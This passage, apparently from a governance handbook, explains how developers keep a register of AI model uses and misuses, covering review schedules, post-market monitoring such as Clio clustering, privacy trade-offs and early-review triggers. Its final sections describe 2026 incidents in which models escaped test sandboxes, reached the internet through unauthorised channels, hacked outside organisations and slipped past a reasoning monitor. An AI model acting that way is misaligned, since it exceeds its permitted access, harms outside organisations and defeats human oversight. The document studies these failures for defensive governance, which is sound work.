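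Barrett and colleagues do not say whether a milestone review restarts the year. The two possible readings give different deadlines:

| Review completed | Next annual limit if each review restarts the year | Next annual limit if the anniversary is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2026 | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| 10 June 2026 | 10 June 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| 1 October 2026 | 1 October 2027 | 1 March 2027 |

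The wording fits a restart slightly better, because an interval normally runs from the last review. A restart also means the team doesn't have to repeat in March a review it did thoroughly in October.

Letting a milestone review restart the clock for the whole register is risky when the review is narrow. In June the team will probably look at entries that involve tools, and in October at those that depend on new capabilities. Neither review has to include the widower's entry. If both restart the clock for every entry, his could go unchecked for 19 months, from 1 March 2026 to 1 October 2027. The team can avoid this by keeping a separate date for each entry and changing it only when somebody has rechecked that entry. The search for missing cases also needs its own date, because those cases have no entries in the register.

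### Does the annual limit ever matter?

If each review restarts the one-year clock, the dates available for 2026 support the view that companies that release models often rarely reach the annual limit. Anthropic already had Claude Mythos 5 on 15 July, the date that its August Risk Report describes, and it released Mythos 5.2 117 days later, on 9 November. OpenAI had two obvious occasions for a review 65 days apart. On 1 September it announced that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards, and on 5 November it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, according to the list of announcements on its *Safety* page. These are only a few dates from two companies, but both gaps are far shorter than a year.

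Frequent releases can also stop. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). If a developer in that position counted only releases as milestones and last held a review on 9 November 2026, its next review might not be due until the annual limit, 9 November 2027.

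An older model can also reach the annual limit while releases continue. If the chatbot's developer releases version 4 in November, the retailer may stay on version 3 because its staff are used to it. The release review examines version 4. Unless the team includes version 3 as well, the entries for version 3 keep their old dates, and the annual limit may be the only trigger for reviewing them. The team should therefore count the year separately for each model still in service.

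### How milestones fail

Many changes are too small to count as a milestone. The version of GPT-4o that flattered users in April 2025, for example, was only an update to an existing model. Small changes also add up. If a developer updates its model every month, and each update raises the model's score on a fraud test by 3%, the score will rise by 43% in a year. A developer that holds a review only after a 10% rise will never hold one if it compares each version with the one before. Comparing each version with the last one reviewed would trigger a review at the fourth update. Anthropic's old rule avoided this problem by counting accumulated improvements.

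A company can avoid a review tied to a milestone by renaming the milestone. Opening a chatbot to a million people as a "preview" exposes it to the same fraudsters as a launch would. It's safer to define milestones by what changes for users, such as who has access and what the model can do for them, than by the name of the release.

Other reviews happen on schedule but too late to change much. If the team meets on 8 June about tool access planned for 10 June, the company has probably already announced the feature, and the retailer may have trained its staff. Unless the team cancels the release, it can do little more than add a warning to the screen. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. An evaluation of that length would have to start by 13 May to finish before 10 June, leaving no time to fix any problems.

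OpenAI's handling of Astra shows the advantage of starting early. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the model might reach the Critical threshold. OpenAI ran more evaluations and reported its conclusion two weeks later in *Path to Astra*, while it could still strengthen the safeguards before release. The chatbot's developer could similarly hold the main review when it decides to build the email connection, then briefly check just before launch whether the finished feature matches what the team reviewed.

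## How observed use adds new entries to the list

Everything a team checks before launch depends partly on predictions about how people will use the product. Once customers can send email through the letter-writing chatbot, the developer can start to learn what they do with it. Small firms may use it to chase late payments, schools may use it to report absences, and somebody will probably try to email ten thousand strangers.

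In the Berkeley profile, Barrett and colleagues rely on two sources of new entries: downstream exploration and monitoring of the model's API, the connection through which other companies' software uses it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) explains that exploration turns up so much because far more people use a released model than are on any test team, and they connect it to more tools and improve it with further training or better prompts. The paper recommends that developers follow what people build on their APIs and what researchers publish about new techniques.

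The profile also repeats NIST's advice to review "off-label" uses, especially in settings the organisation considers high-risk. The term comes from medicine, where a doctor may prescribe a drug for a condition its label doesn't mention.

### Monitoring methods in the EU code

Under Measure 3.5 of the EU code, signatories carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting information about a model's use and effects after release. The code lists eleven example methods. Signatories must consider all of them but don't have to use every one. The results help a signatory identify systemic risks, judge whether they are still acceptable and decide whether its Model Report needs an update. A company that sells its own chatbot must also monitor the model in that chatbot.

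The measure covers only systemic risks, but a developer could use the same methods for its full register. The table applies all eleven methods to the letter-writing chatbot, using invented findings.

| Method | What it might add to the register |
|---|---|
| User feedback, anonymous reporting channels and incident forms | A tenant reports that the chatbot invented a legal deadline |
| Bug bounties, which are payments for reporting flaws | A researcher hides an instruction in a customer's complaint, and the chatbot obeys it |
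| Public evaluations and leaderboards; support for outside research | A university finds that the model gets dates wrong in Polish |
| Regular talks with the people affected | A bereavement charity describes clients who talk to the chatbot every night |
| Watching software repositories, known malware, forums and social media | A popular post recommends the chatbot for disputing parking fines |
| Analysing inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy | Hundreds of new accounts ask for nearly the same message |
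| Recording breaches of the usage rules and any harm that follows | One banned use turns out to be far more common than the others |
| Monitoring what outsiders can't see, such as the model's hidden reasoning | The model notices that a request looks fraudulent, then completes it |

Most of these methods don't require the developer to read anyone's conversations, which matters because the developer can't access some of them and has good reasons not to read many others.

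### Classifiers for known misuse

A classifier is a program that sorts conversations into categories the developer defined in advance, such as "message in a bank's name". It can check every conversation and count how often a known misuse occurs, but it is little help in finding a use that has no category. It would label the widower's conversations "none of the above", along with millions of others.

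Classifiers also miss misuse that falls within their categories. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested five specialised detectors and asked several general language models whether the same kinds of requests were harmful. The specialised detectors missed many plainly harmful requests, and the general models did better. Each general model recognised at least three quarters of the harmful requests about fraud, but none recognised more than 30% of those for expert advice, probably because a harmful request for legal or medical advice often looks just like a harmless one. The researchers tested only single text messages and had no access to the monitors that large AI companies run themselves, so the results may not apply to those monitors.

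Even a good detector produces many false alarms when misuse is rare. GPT-4, which did best overall in the test, caught 87% of plainly harmful requests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. Suppose a detector with the same error rates checks a million conversations, of which 100 are fraudulent. It flags 87 of the fraudulent conversations and about 15,000 harmless ones. Only one in 173 flagged conversations is fraudulent, and a team that reads 200 a day would need 75 days to review them all.

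### Clustering for uses nobody listed

Clustering groups similar conversations together without a list of categories. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described a system that Anthropic built to do this for conversations with its Claude models. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, such as its topic or the task, and leaves out private details.
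2. A second model turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into groups. It starts with a set number of central points, assigns each description to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its group, and repeats this until the groups settle.
4. The system discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts.
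5. A language model reads examples from each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
6. Another check by a language model removes any summary that still contains private information.

The system then arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from broad headings such as writing help down to narrow ones. An analyst can browse the groups on a map and colour them by size, growth or the share of requests that Claude refused. If enough people talk to the chatbot about a death in the family, their conversations form a group even though nobody put bereavement on a list. The analyst still has to notice the group and see why it matters.

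To test accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. The system put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably harder to sort. Tamkin and colleagues warn that the method may do badly on rare topics and on conversations that belong in more than one category. For example, the widower's conversation begins with a pension form and ends with his wife, and the system could easily group it with conversations about pension forms.

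A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 in computing, so a developer could do one every month for less than $600 a year in computing costs. The staff who interpret the results would cost far more.

### What Anthropic found in its logs

In a million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, the largest category was building web and mobile applications, at just over 10%. The narrower categories are more useful for the list because they may include uses a developer has overlooked, such as interpreting dreams, running tabletop role-playing games and modeling traffic flow. Another is care for the elderly, which was more likely to come up in Japanese and Chinese conversations than in others, and where a mistake might do real harm.

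Anthropic also used Clio to look for misuse, and Tamkin and colleagues describe three cases. In one, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together to produce spam, and removed them. In another, a network of accounts used the same elaborate prompt to generate sexual role-play. In the third, several accounts were reselling access to Claude.

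Reselling access to a model can weaken the safeguards against other misuses in the register. A limit on what new accounts can generate does little if a fraudster rents access to an older account, and the developer knows only who the reseller is. Resale is easy to leave off a list of misuses because the text that resellers' customers produce may be ordinary.

Claude gave each conversation a concern score from 1 to 5, and the researchers found errors in Anthropic's existing classifiers by looking for groups where the classifiers disagreed with the score. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They also wrongly flagged job applications, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. The researchers treated Claude's score as correct, so they would have missed any error that Claude and the classifiers shared.

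Anthropic ran the same analysis after it gave Claude control of a computer desktop in October 2024, because it doubted it had foreseen every risk. Staff used the results to adjust safeguards and act against accounts. Before the US elections that autumn, Anthropic prepared for large-scale misleading content and impersonation, but most of the election activity it removed was ordinary campaign material, which its rules also forbid.

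For threat reports, companies investigate suspicious accounts instead of a broad sample, so they can describe one operation in detail. In the Chinese influence operation that OpenAI reported in 2025, ChatGPT's records contained the drafts, but confirming that newspapers had printed them required evidence from outside those records. Such a finding changes an entry's harm field, because an article in a real newspaper can do more damage than one that nobody reads. Threat reports are a poor guide to how common a misuse is, because a company can describe only the operations it caught, and it chooses which of those to publish.

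### Recent usage studies

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish usage figures several times a year. Anthropic's reports include one from March (Anthropic, 2026) and one from June (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI released country-by-country figures in August in *From asking to doing* (2026). A 2025 OpenAI study covered roughly 1.5 million conversations, according to *OpenAI Signals*, a blog post by the market research company MFour. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* summarises the main usage shares.

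| Figures | Sample | Main shares |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1.5 million consumer conversations | Practical guidance about 29% of use; tutoring about 10% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | A million conversations from Claude.ai and the API, from one week in February | The ten most common tasks made up 19% of Claude.ai use |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Continuous daily samples, including April and May | Explanations 17% of chat and Cowork conversations, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11% |
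| OpenAI, August 2026 | Messages from individual accounts, April to June | Practical guidance, writing and information-seeking led; multimedia 7.8% |

The shares aren't directly comparable because OpenAI's August figures are based on messages and Anthropic's are based on conversations. If the widower sends 60 messages in an evening, they add 60 to OpenAI's count but only one to Anthropic's.

The sampling dates also matter. Anthropic's earlier reports each used a seven-day sample, and PPC Land gives the dates for the March report as 5 to 12 February. With daily samples, Anthropic found that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A developer that checks one week in February could easily underestimate this use, just before the weeks when a wrong answer costs people most.

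Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, with more emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. Requests for sleep advice peaked at around five in the morning. A team that thinks of its product as an office tool might not have listed these uses. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports a similar shift over a longer period, with the work-related share of consumer ChatGPT use declining steadily from July 2024 to December 2025 in OpenAI's analysis of 100,000 conversations.

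New features also create new uses. After OpenAI released a new image tool in April 2026, multimedia became the fastest-growing use of ChatGPT. It made up more than one in ten messages in Brazil and Colombia.

In its March report, Anthropic found that almost all the tasks in its sample had already appeared in an earlier sample. But Anthropic matches conversations to tasks from O*NET, a US catalogue of what people do in their jobs, so a use that isn't part of a job, such as talking about a dead wife, can't appear as a new task. The finding is therefore weak evidence that the list of uses is nearly complete, and better evidence that the mix of work tasks changes faster than the list does. The ten most common tasks fell from 24% of Claude.ai use in November 2025 to 19% in February. The Decoder puts coding at 35% and notes that it was moving to the API.

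Figures on consumer use are a poor guide to how businesses use a model. In a September 2025 report, Anthropic classed 77% of business use through its API as automation, in which people hand over a task with little further input, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai. OpenAI's regular figures leave out business accounts and its programming tool Codex, so they probably underrepresent business and technical uses, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026).

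Reporting only the share of use in each broad category can also hide a use that affects many people. More than a billion people use ChatGPT. If one in ten thousand used it to decide whether to stop taking a medicine, that would be more than 100,000 people, but a chart of the main categories would not show this use.

### Where monitoring fails

The rule that discards small groups protects privacy, but it can remove uses that belong in the register. In January, Anthropic (2026) counted over 3,000 different work tasks on Claude.ai, with the top ten making up 24% of conversations. The other tasks averaged about one conversation in 4,000. A use of that size would appear about 25 times in a sample of 100,000. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's results, gives a group of fewer than 50 chats as an example of what Clio would remove. A sample of a million would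 be large enough to keep this use, but not a use a hundred times rarer.

For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum group sizes, but Tamkin and colleagues say the method still won't find an isolated case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Sampling makes such cases even easier to miss. If a service handles 100 million conversations a month and the developer analyses a million, a plot that takes ten conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in the sample.

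Clustering can make it harder to notice a harmful project that someone has split into harmless-looking requests. If an invoice fraud is split into a payment reminder, a translation and a spreadsheet question, each request ends up in a large group of honest ones.

AI agents shorten the user's part of the record. In Anthropic's June figures, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges in the chat and Cowork products, but only one human prompt in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A monitor that reads what people type has much less to read there, so it also needs to examine what the agent does.

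The developer may have no record of how business customers use its model. The published Clio results exclude these customers. Anthropic also analyses part of its API traffic for safety investigations, but it leaves out certain accounts, including trusted organisations with "Zero Retention" agreements. If the retailer had such an agreement, the chatbot's developer would not learn from its logs that staff had begun asking which complaints deserved a refund.

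A developer should record which channels it monitors. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) counted this as a measure of openness and gave a company credit for disclosing that it did not monitor a channel. A register should clearly distinguish channels where no misuse was found from channels that have no logs.

Developers have the most difficulty observing how downloadable models are used, because the conversations take place on other people's computers. They can still look for public traces in forums, software repositories and malware. They can also add a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies text from the model, though someone who controls the software can often turn it off.

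### The privacy objection

A widower who talks to a chatbot about his wife has not agreed to take part in a study of bereavement. A company that analyses every conversation to find a few fraudsters also analyses millions of innocent ones. Tamkin and colleagues accept that people may find Clio invasive, and that someone could misuse a similar system in ways that interfere with civil liberties.

Anthropic's main safeguard in Clio is that analysts see summaries of groups of conversations instead of the conversations themselves. In a test on 5,000 conversations, researchers found no private information in the final summaries. They defined private information broadly enough to include details that could identify a business with 15 employees. Clio does not support analysis by location, and Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts based on its results. For its usage figures, OpenAI removed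 personal information from messages before classifiers processed them, and its researchers did not read the raw text.

These protections have no mathematical guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues considered differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change a published result, but found it difficult to apply to written summaries. They instead rely on several imperfect layers of protection and acknowledge that more than one could fail in the same case. A test on 5,000 conversations also can't rule out a leak that happens once in 100,000 conversations.

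The privacy protections are also weakest in the investigations most likely to find serious misuse. For safety work, Anthropic removes the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and can trace results to individual accounts, though it limits access to a small number of authorised staff. Some such access is hard to avoid, because a company can't close a fraudster's account without identifying it.

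A register needs much less than this. It can record that people use the chatbot to talk about bereavement without including anyone's name or words. A developer can therefore find new uses from summaries of groups of conversations, and let staff open an account only when they have a specific reason to suspect it. This would answer much of the objection, though not for people who don't want a company to analyse their conversations at all.

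Protecting privacy still conflicts with keeping records long enough to trace a fraud that unfolds slowly. The EU code warns that information about the lead-up to a serious incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the company learns of it.

### What outsiders can supply

Conversations rarely show what happened afterwards. The developer's records might contain the tenant's letter, but only the tenant knows that the deadline was wrong and that she lost her deposit. She could tell the developer through one of the reporting channels that Barrett and colleagues describe in the 2022 guidance. Their example is OpenAI's policy on reports of security flaws. In the later profile, they add ways for people to appeal and obtain redress, which give someone a better reason to report a problem than a feedback button does.

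Outside testers can find misuses before criminals do. Under Measure 3.5, independent evaluators should normally be able to test the version of a model with the fewest safeguards as well as the one on sale. This access is especially useful before a developer publishes the weights. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it usually may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

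Incident databases show what has gone wrong with other companies' models. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers also share their incidents there, including near misses. News coverage shapes what these databases contain, so they are more useful for suggesting entries than for ranking them. For each new incident, the team can ask whether its own model could do the same and whether the register already covers it. If a rival's chatbot sends a customer's medical details to the wrong address, the team has good reason to look at the new email connection.

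Downstream developers can fill the largest gap, because they may keep the records that the model's developer has agreed not to keep. The retailer could report every quarter what its staff use the chatbot for, which uses it has stopped and what has gone wrong, without handing over any conversations. Samwald and colleagues note that such cooperation may require information-sharing agreements. The retailer may be reluctant to report its own mistakes, so the agreement should state that it won't lose its account merely for reporting them.

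### From a finding to an entry

Suppose that, three weeks after the email connection opens, a group of 1,900 conversations from 240 accounts appears under the title "reminders about unpaid invoices". The register doesn't list this use, and the summary suggests that small firms are chasing late payers. In the same week, a plumber forwards an emailed invoice for advertising he never ordered.

The plumber's message gives the developer a reason to inspect one account. Authorised staff find that its owner has been billing strangers for imaginary services. They search for the same wording elsewhere and find it in 11 more accounts. The other 228 may all be legitimate, but nobody has checked them, and the register should record that.

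The team then compares the fraud with the existing entry for bank messages. The safeguard in that entry detects accounts that send thousands of messages in a night, so it would miss these 12 accounts, which each send about 20 a day. The invoice fraud therefore needs its own entry, with the complaint and the 12 accounts as evidence. The team also records when the first false invoice went out, to help it judge later whether it should have foreseen the problem. It decides separately whether the finding justifies an early review of other entries.

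The developer can now train a classifier on the false invoices and start counting them. It first has to test the classifier on genuine reminders, because closing the account of a small firm that is owed money would harm the firm. Writing genuine reminders also gets an entry, with a note that nobody has yet tested how often the chatbot gets the amount wrong.

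## Events that trigger an early review

When the plumber complained about the false invoice, the next scheduled review could have been months away. A team that waits until something happens to decide whether it justifies an early review will usually find a reason to keep to the schedule. Agreeing on the triggers in advance is safer, and the EU code of practice includes a list to start from.

### Five grounds in the EU code

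Besides the six-monthly update, Measure 7.6 of the code requires a signatory to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. Samwald and colleagues give five examples. The measure does not cover the register of uses and misuses, but the same grounds also apply to it, as these invented examples for the letter-writing chatbot show.

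| Ground | Example | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| A condition stated in the report has come about | The report said its conclusion would fail if unverified users could send bulk email, and a verified firm has begun renting out its account | Access and decision fields for fraud |
| The model has changed or will change | The developer plans to let the model use ten times as much computing power for each answer | The model's contribution to every misuse |
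| Its use or its integration into other systems has changed | A software firm builds the chatbot into the booking systems of 300 clinics | Invented dates; leaks of medical details |
| A serious incident or near miss has occurred | A rival's similar chatbot emails one patient's details to another | The entry for the email connection |
| The evaluations no longer hold | The 500 old complaints used to test for false promises turn up in the training data | Evidence for the customer-service entry |

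Incidents involving similar models also trigger an early review, and so do near misses. A bank may stop 400 fraudulent payments before any money leaves, but the fraudsters' method evidently works on customers.

Evaluations can also become unreliable when people use a model in ways the tests did not cover. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from what it had learned.

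As at any other milestone, a signatory that deliberately changes its model must finish the assessment, update the report, and put any necessary safeguards identified by the assessment in place before customers get the change. The update includes a changelog explaining what changed in the report and why. Because the code counts changes that will happen, the decision to give the chatbot more computing power is a ground for review months before launch.

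The code allows the signatory "a reasonable amount of time" after it learns of an event it did not choose. The chatbot could therefore stay in the 300 clinics during the reassessment, unless the signatory finds that the risk is unacceptable or soon will be.

### Conditions stated in advance

Measure 7.2 requires signatories to state when their justification would fail, for instance if the model gained the ability to send email. Writing such conditions down makes a trigger testable, because the team commits to them before it is under pressure to meet a launch date. Later, someone who had no part in the original decision can check whether the product meets the condition.

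This only works if the condition is specific. After every update, a tester can check whether "fewer than five of the 200 prompts in our fraud test produce a usable letter", but whether "the safeguards remain effective" is a matter of judgement.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the code and California's frontier AI law, says that OpenAI documents such conditions. Outsiders might not see them, since the code requires signatories to publish only summaries of their Model Reports, and only where this helps assess or reduce systemic risks.

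Since 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has publicly committed the company to safeguards during development for any model that reaches a Critical threshold, whether or not it plans to release the model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. It then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and eleven days later it reported that many Astra workloads were still paused because they had not yet met stricter security requirements. The commitment was public, so anyone could compare OpenAI's response with it.

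Stated conditions can cover only what the team foresaw. The other four grounds are needed for everything else.

### What a usable trigger contains

Even a specific condition leads to a review only if someone notices it has been met and is required to act. A usable trigger has five parts, shown here for the chatbot's fraud entry.

| Part | Example | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Observable signal | Confirmed reports of letters in a bank's name | The team waits for a general feeling that fraud is getting worse |
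| Threshold | Ten reports in a week, or a single loss above $100,000 | Every bad week starts a new argument |
| Owner | The head of abuse prevention, with a named deputy | Everyone who sees the reports assumes that somebody else is dealing with them |
| Deadline | Two working days to decide, 15 to finish the review | The investigation drifts until the next scheduled review |
| Default action | If nobody decides in time, new accounts lose bulk sending and the review begins | Doing nothing becomes a decision to carry on |

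The default action should be easy to reverse. A team will hesitate to set a trigger that shuts down the whole chatbot, and will be tempted to disable the trigger after the first false alarm. Suspending bulk sending for new accounts, by contrast, inconveniences a few honest firms for a few days.

In August 2026, OpenAI described a working trigger with all five parts. The signal comes from automated monitors that examine what a model does and, where available, its reasoning. The threshold is a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The system then pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

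By November, OpenAI's training jobs stopped automatically if monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet, and the company could halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

Responding to these alarms contains the problem but does not correct the register. The team therefore needs one deadline, in minutes or hours, for stopping the harm and another, in days or weeks, for working out which entries were wrong.

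METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) suggests that developers run light tests at several points, including at every doubling of effective compute, at the end of each post-training phase, and before new teams get access, the model gets new tools, or it runs significant internal operations. Developers can observe all of these signals without waiting for a complaint.

### Choosing a threshold: an illustration

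The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the developer receives an average of four reports a week of one kind of fraud. Some weeks will bring one report and others seven, even if nothing has changed. If reports arrive independently and at a steady average rate λ, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k reports in a week:

P(k) = e^(−λ) · λ^k / k!

With λ = 4, the probability of a weekly count of ten or more is about 0.8%, so a threshold of ten gives a false alarm about once every two years. If the true rate doubles to eight, the trigger fires in about 28% of weeks.

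| Threshold | False alarms at four a week | Chance of firing each week at eight a week | Average wait after the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 reports | 5.1% of weeks | 55% | About 2 weeks |
| 10 reports | 0.8% of weeks | 28% | About 3½ weeks |
| 12 reports | 0.09% of weeks | 11% | About 9 weeks |

A lower threshold catches the doubling sooner but takes more staff time. A threshold of ten takes little staff time for one entry, but a register with 80 such triggers would produce about 34 false alarms a year. After a few months of these, staff may start to dismiss real alarms.

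A lasting increase is easier to detect by counting reports over a longer period. Over four weeks, the developer would expect 16 reports normally and 32 after a doubling. A threshold of 27 gives a false alarm in under 1% of normal four-week periods and detects a doubling in about 83% of the periods that follow one. But a burst in the first week may not get attention until the fourth. A developer could use both weekly and four-week counts, with a high weekly threshold for bursts.

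The calculation fails when reports are not independent. A newspaper article may prompt 20 people to report the same letter, so all reports about one account should count as one. The average can also rise without misuse becoming more common. If the number of users doubles, reports will probably double too, so the developer should count reports per million conversations, while remembering that twice as many people are being defrauded.

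A single severe event is enough to trigger an early review. Suppose the team expected a fraud large enough to bankrupt a hospital only once in a hundred years. If that estimate were right, the chance of seeing one in the first year would be about 1%, so a single case would be nearly as surprising as ten reports in a week. Waiting for a second case would also mean that another hospital goes bankrupt before the review begins.

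The code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office follow the same reasoning, and a single incident is enough to require a report. Under the code (Samwald and colleagues), a signatory has two days to report after learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health or property.

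### The cyber-testing incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, four developers disclosed that their models had entered outside organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI (2026) was the first, reporting on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and a fourth on 9 September. In all four, Claude models had internet access by mistake during tests built by an outside partner.

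Meta's disclosure came in early August and also involved a misconfiguration by an outside testing company, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). In September, the Indian Express reported that a Google model had hacked three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

The accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention a register of uses, so they don't show whether testing was on one, but they show that both companies had protected testing less carefully than other uses. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that those monitors did not run on the evaluations involved. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applied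 mainly to models that OpenAI had released, and only in some cases to internal ones.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring as part of a large effort to improve its security. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by third parties. The company had noted in July that a test containing only fictional targets may appear to carry little risk.

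The omission is easy to make because a model taking a test looks more like the object of the work than a tool in it. The code requires a Model Report to describe a model's use in evaluating models, which clearly covers a model that marks another's work but less clearly covers the model being tested. But the company's testers are users too, and they often use a version without the normal safeguards. A register entry for them would name the testers and their contractors as the actors, and accidental damage to an outside organisation as the harm. This entry would fit the Berkeley definition of misuse, which includes accidents by intended users.

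These cases match the code's grounds for an update fairly clearly, although Measure 7.6 covers systemic risks of models on the EU market and might not have required an update in every case.

| Developer | Event | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff saw forbidden internet access during training, in late May | Near miss; also a failed condition, if the company had assumed isolation |
| OpenAI | Models entered outside systems in July | Incident |
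| Anthropic | OpenAI's disclosure | Incident with a similar model |
| Anthropic | Its own incidents, and pre-release tests that had given no warning of such severe behaviour | Incident; evaluations no longer hold |
| Meta and Google | Models entered outside systems during tests | Incident |

A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion, so a rule that covers only released models could have missed it. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and the research model was comparable to it in scale. A company that reviewed incidents involving similar models would therefore have had good reason to review Sol again.

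Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company responded after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after the disclosure, and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents that its own monitoring had missed, the earliest from April. It told its testing partner and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its findings on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

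The fast search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. In August, Anthropic found the fourth incident, which dated from January, in those transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The dates of Meta's and Google's disclosures don't show when those companies began looking.

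OpenAI reacted more slowly to its own early evidence. In late May, a team saw agents communicating through an unauthorised channel and reaching the internet. When this activity caused an outage in early July, the security team repaired the fault and tests resumed, but the leaders handling the incident did not know about the channel. An alert on 19 July led to the full investigation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed warnings. OpenAI had a signal nearly eight weeks early, but the people who saw it had no effective rule for whom to alert or when to stop the tests.

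For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations that involve tools. It is also writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report new disclosure deadlines of six business days for a case that is ready, 12 for one that needs a minor investigation, and more for complex cases.

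Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to run tests without internet access by default and to verify this before each test. It also asked them to write prompts that prohibit actions ("You should not access the internet") rather than describe the environment ("You do not have internet access"), because the description may be false, and to use monitors that end any test that goes beyond its limits. Anthropic also added evaluations based on the incidents to its own pre-release testing.

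The companies' safety frameworks changed less. Anthropic has kept its policy from before the disclosures. OpenAI is revising its Preparedness Framework, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as calling its new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) also links the revision to Astra's capabilities. The incident probably sped up changes that OpenAI would have needed anyway.

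Both companies tested their newer monitors on the old records, which is a good way to check a trigger. OpenAI found that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. At Anthropic, monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. But a monitor that checks reasoning afterwards missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, because it classified the targets as simulated based on the model's written reasoning. A trigger should therefore not depend only on the model's account of what it is doing.

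### A warning from outside

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The Centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

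The chatbot's fraud entry, decided on 2 November, was 22 days old. Without an event trigger, the team could have left it unreviewed until the next model release or the following November. The report does not name the chatbot, so the team can't use a trigger based on a count. It could instead adopt a rule that when a national cyber agency warns about a method in the register, the team checks the affected entries within ten working days.

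The team should check resold access first, because it gets around the planned limits on new accounts. It should also re-estimate the marginal risk, now that attackers are using cheap open models. Since the methods were familiar, a long search for new kinds of attack would be a poor use of its time.

Outside warnings also arrive late. The rise began in September, so a developer that saw the same pattern in its own records could have acted weeks before the Centre's report.

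### Who decides what is material

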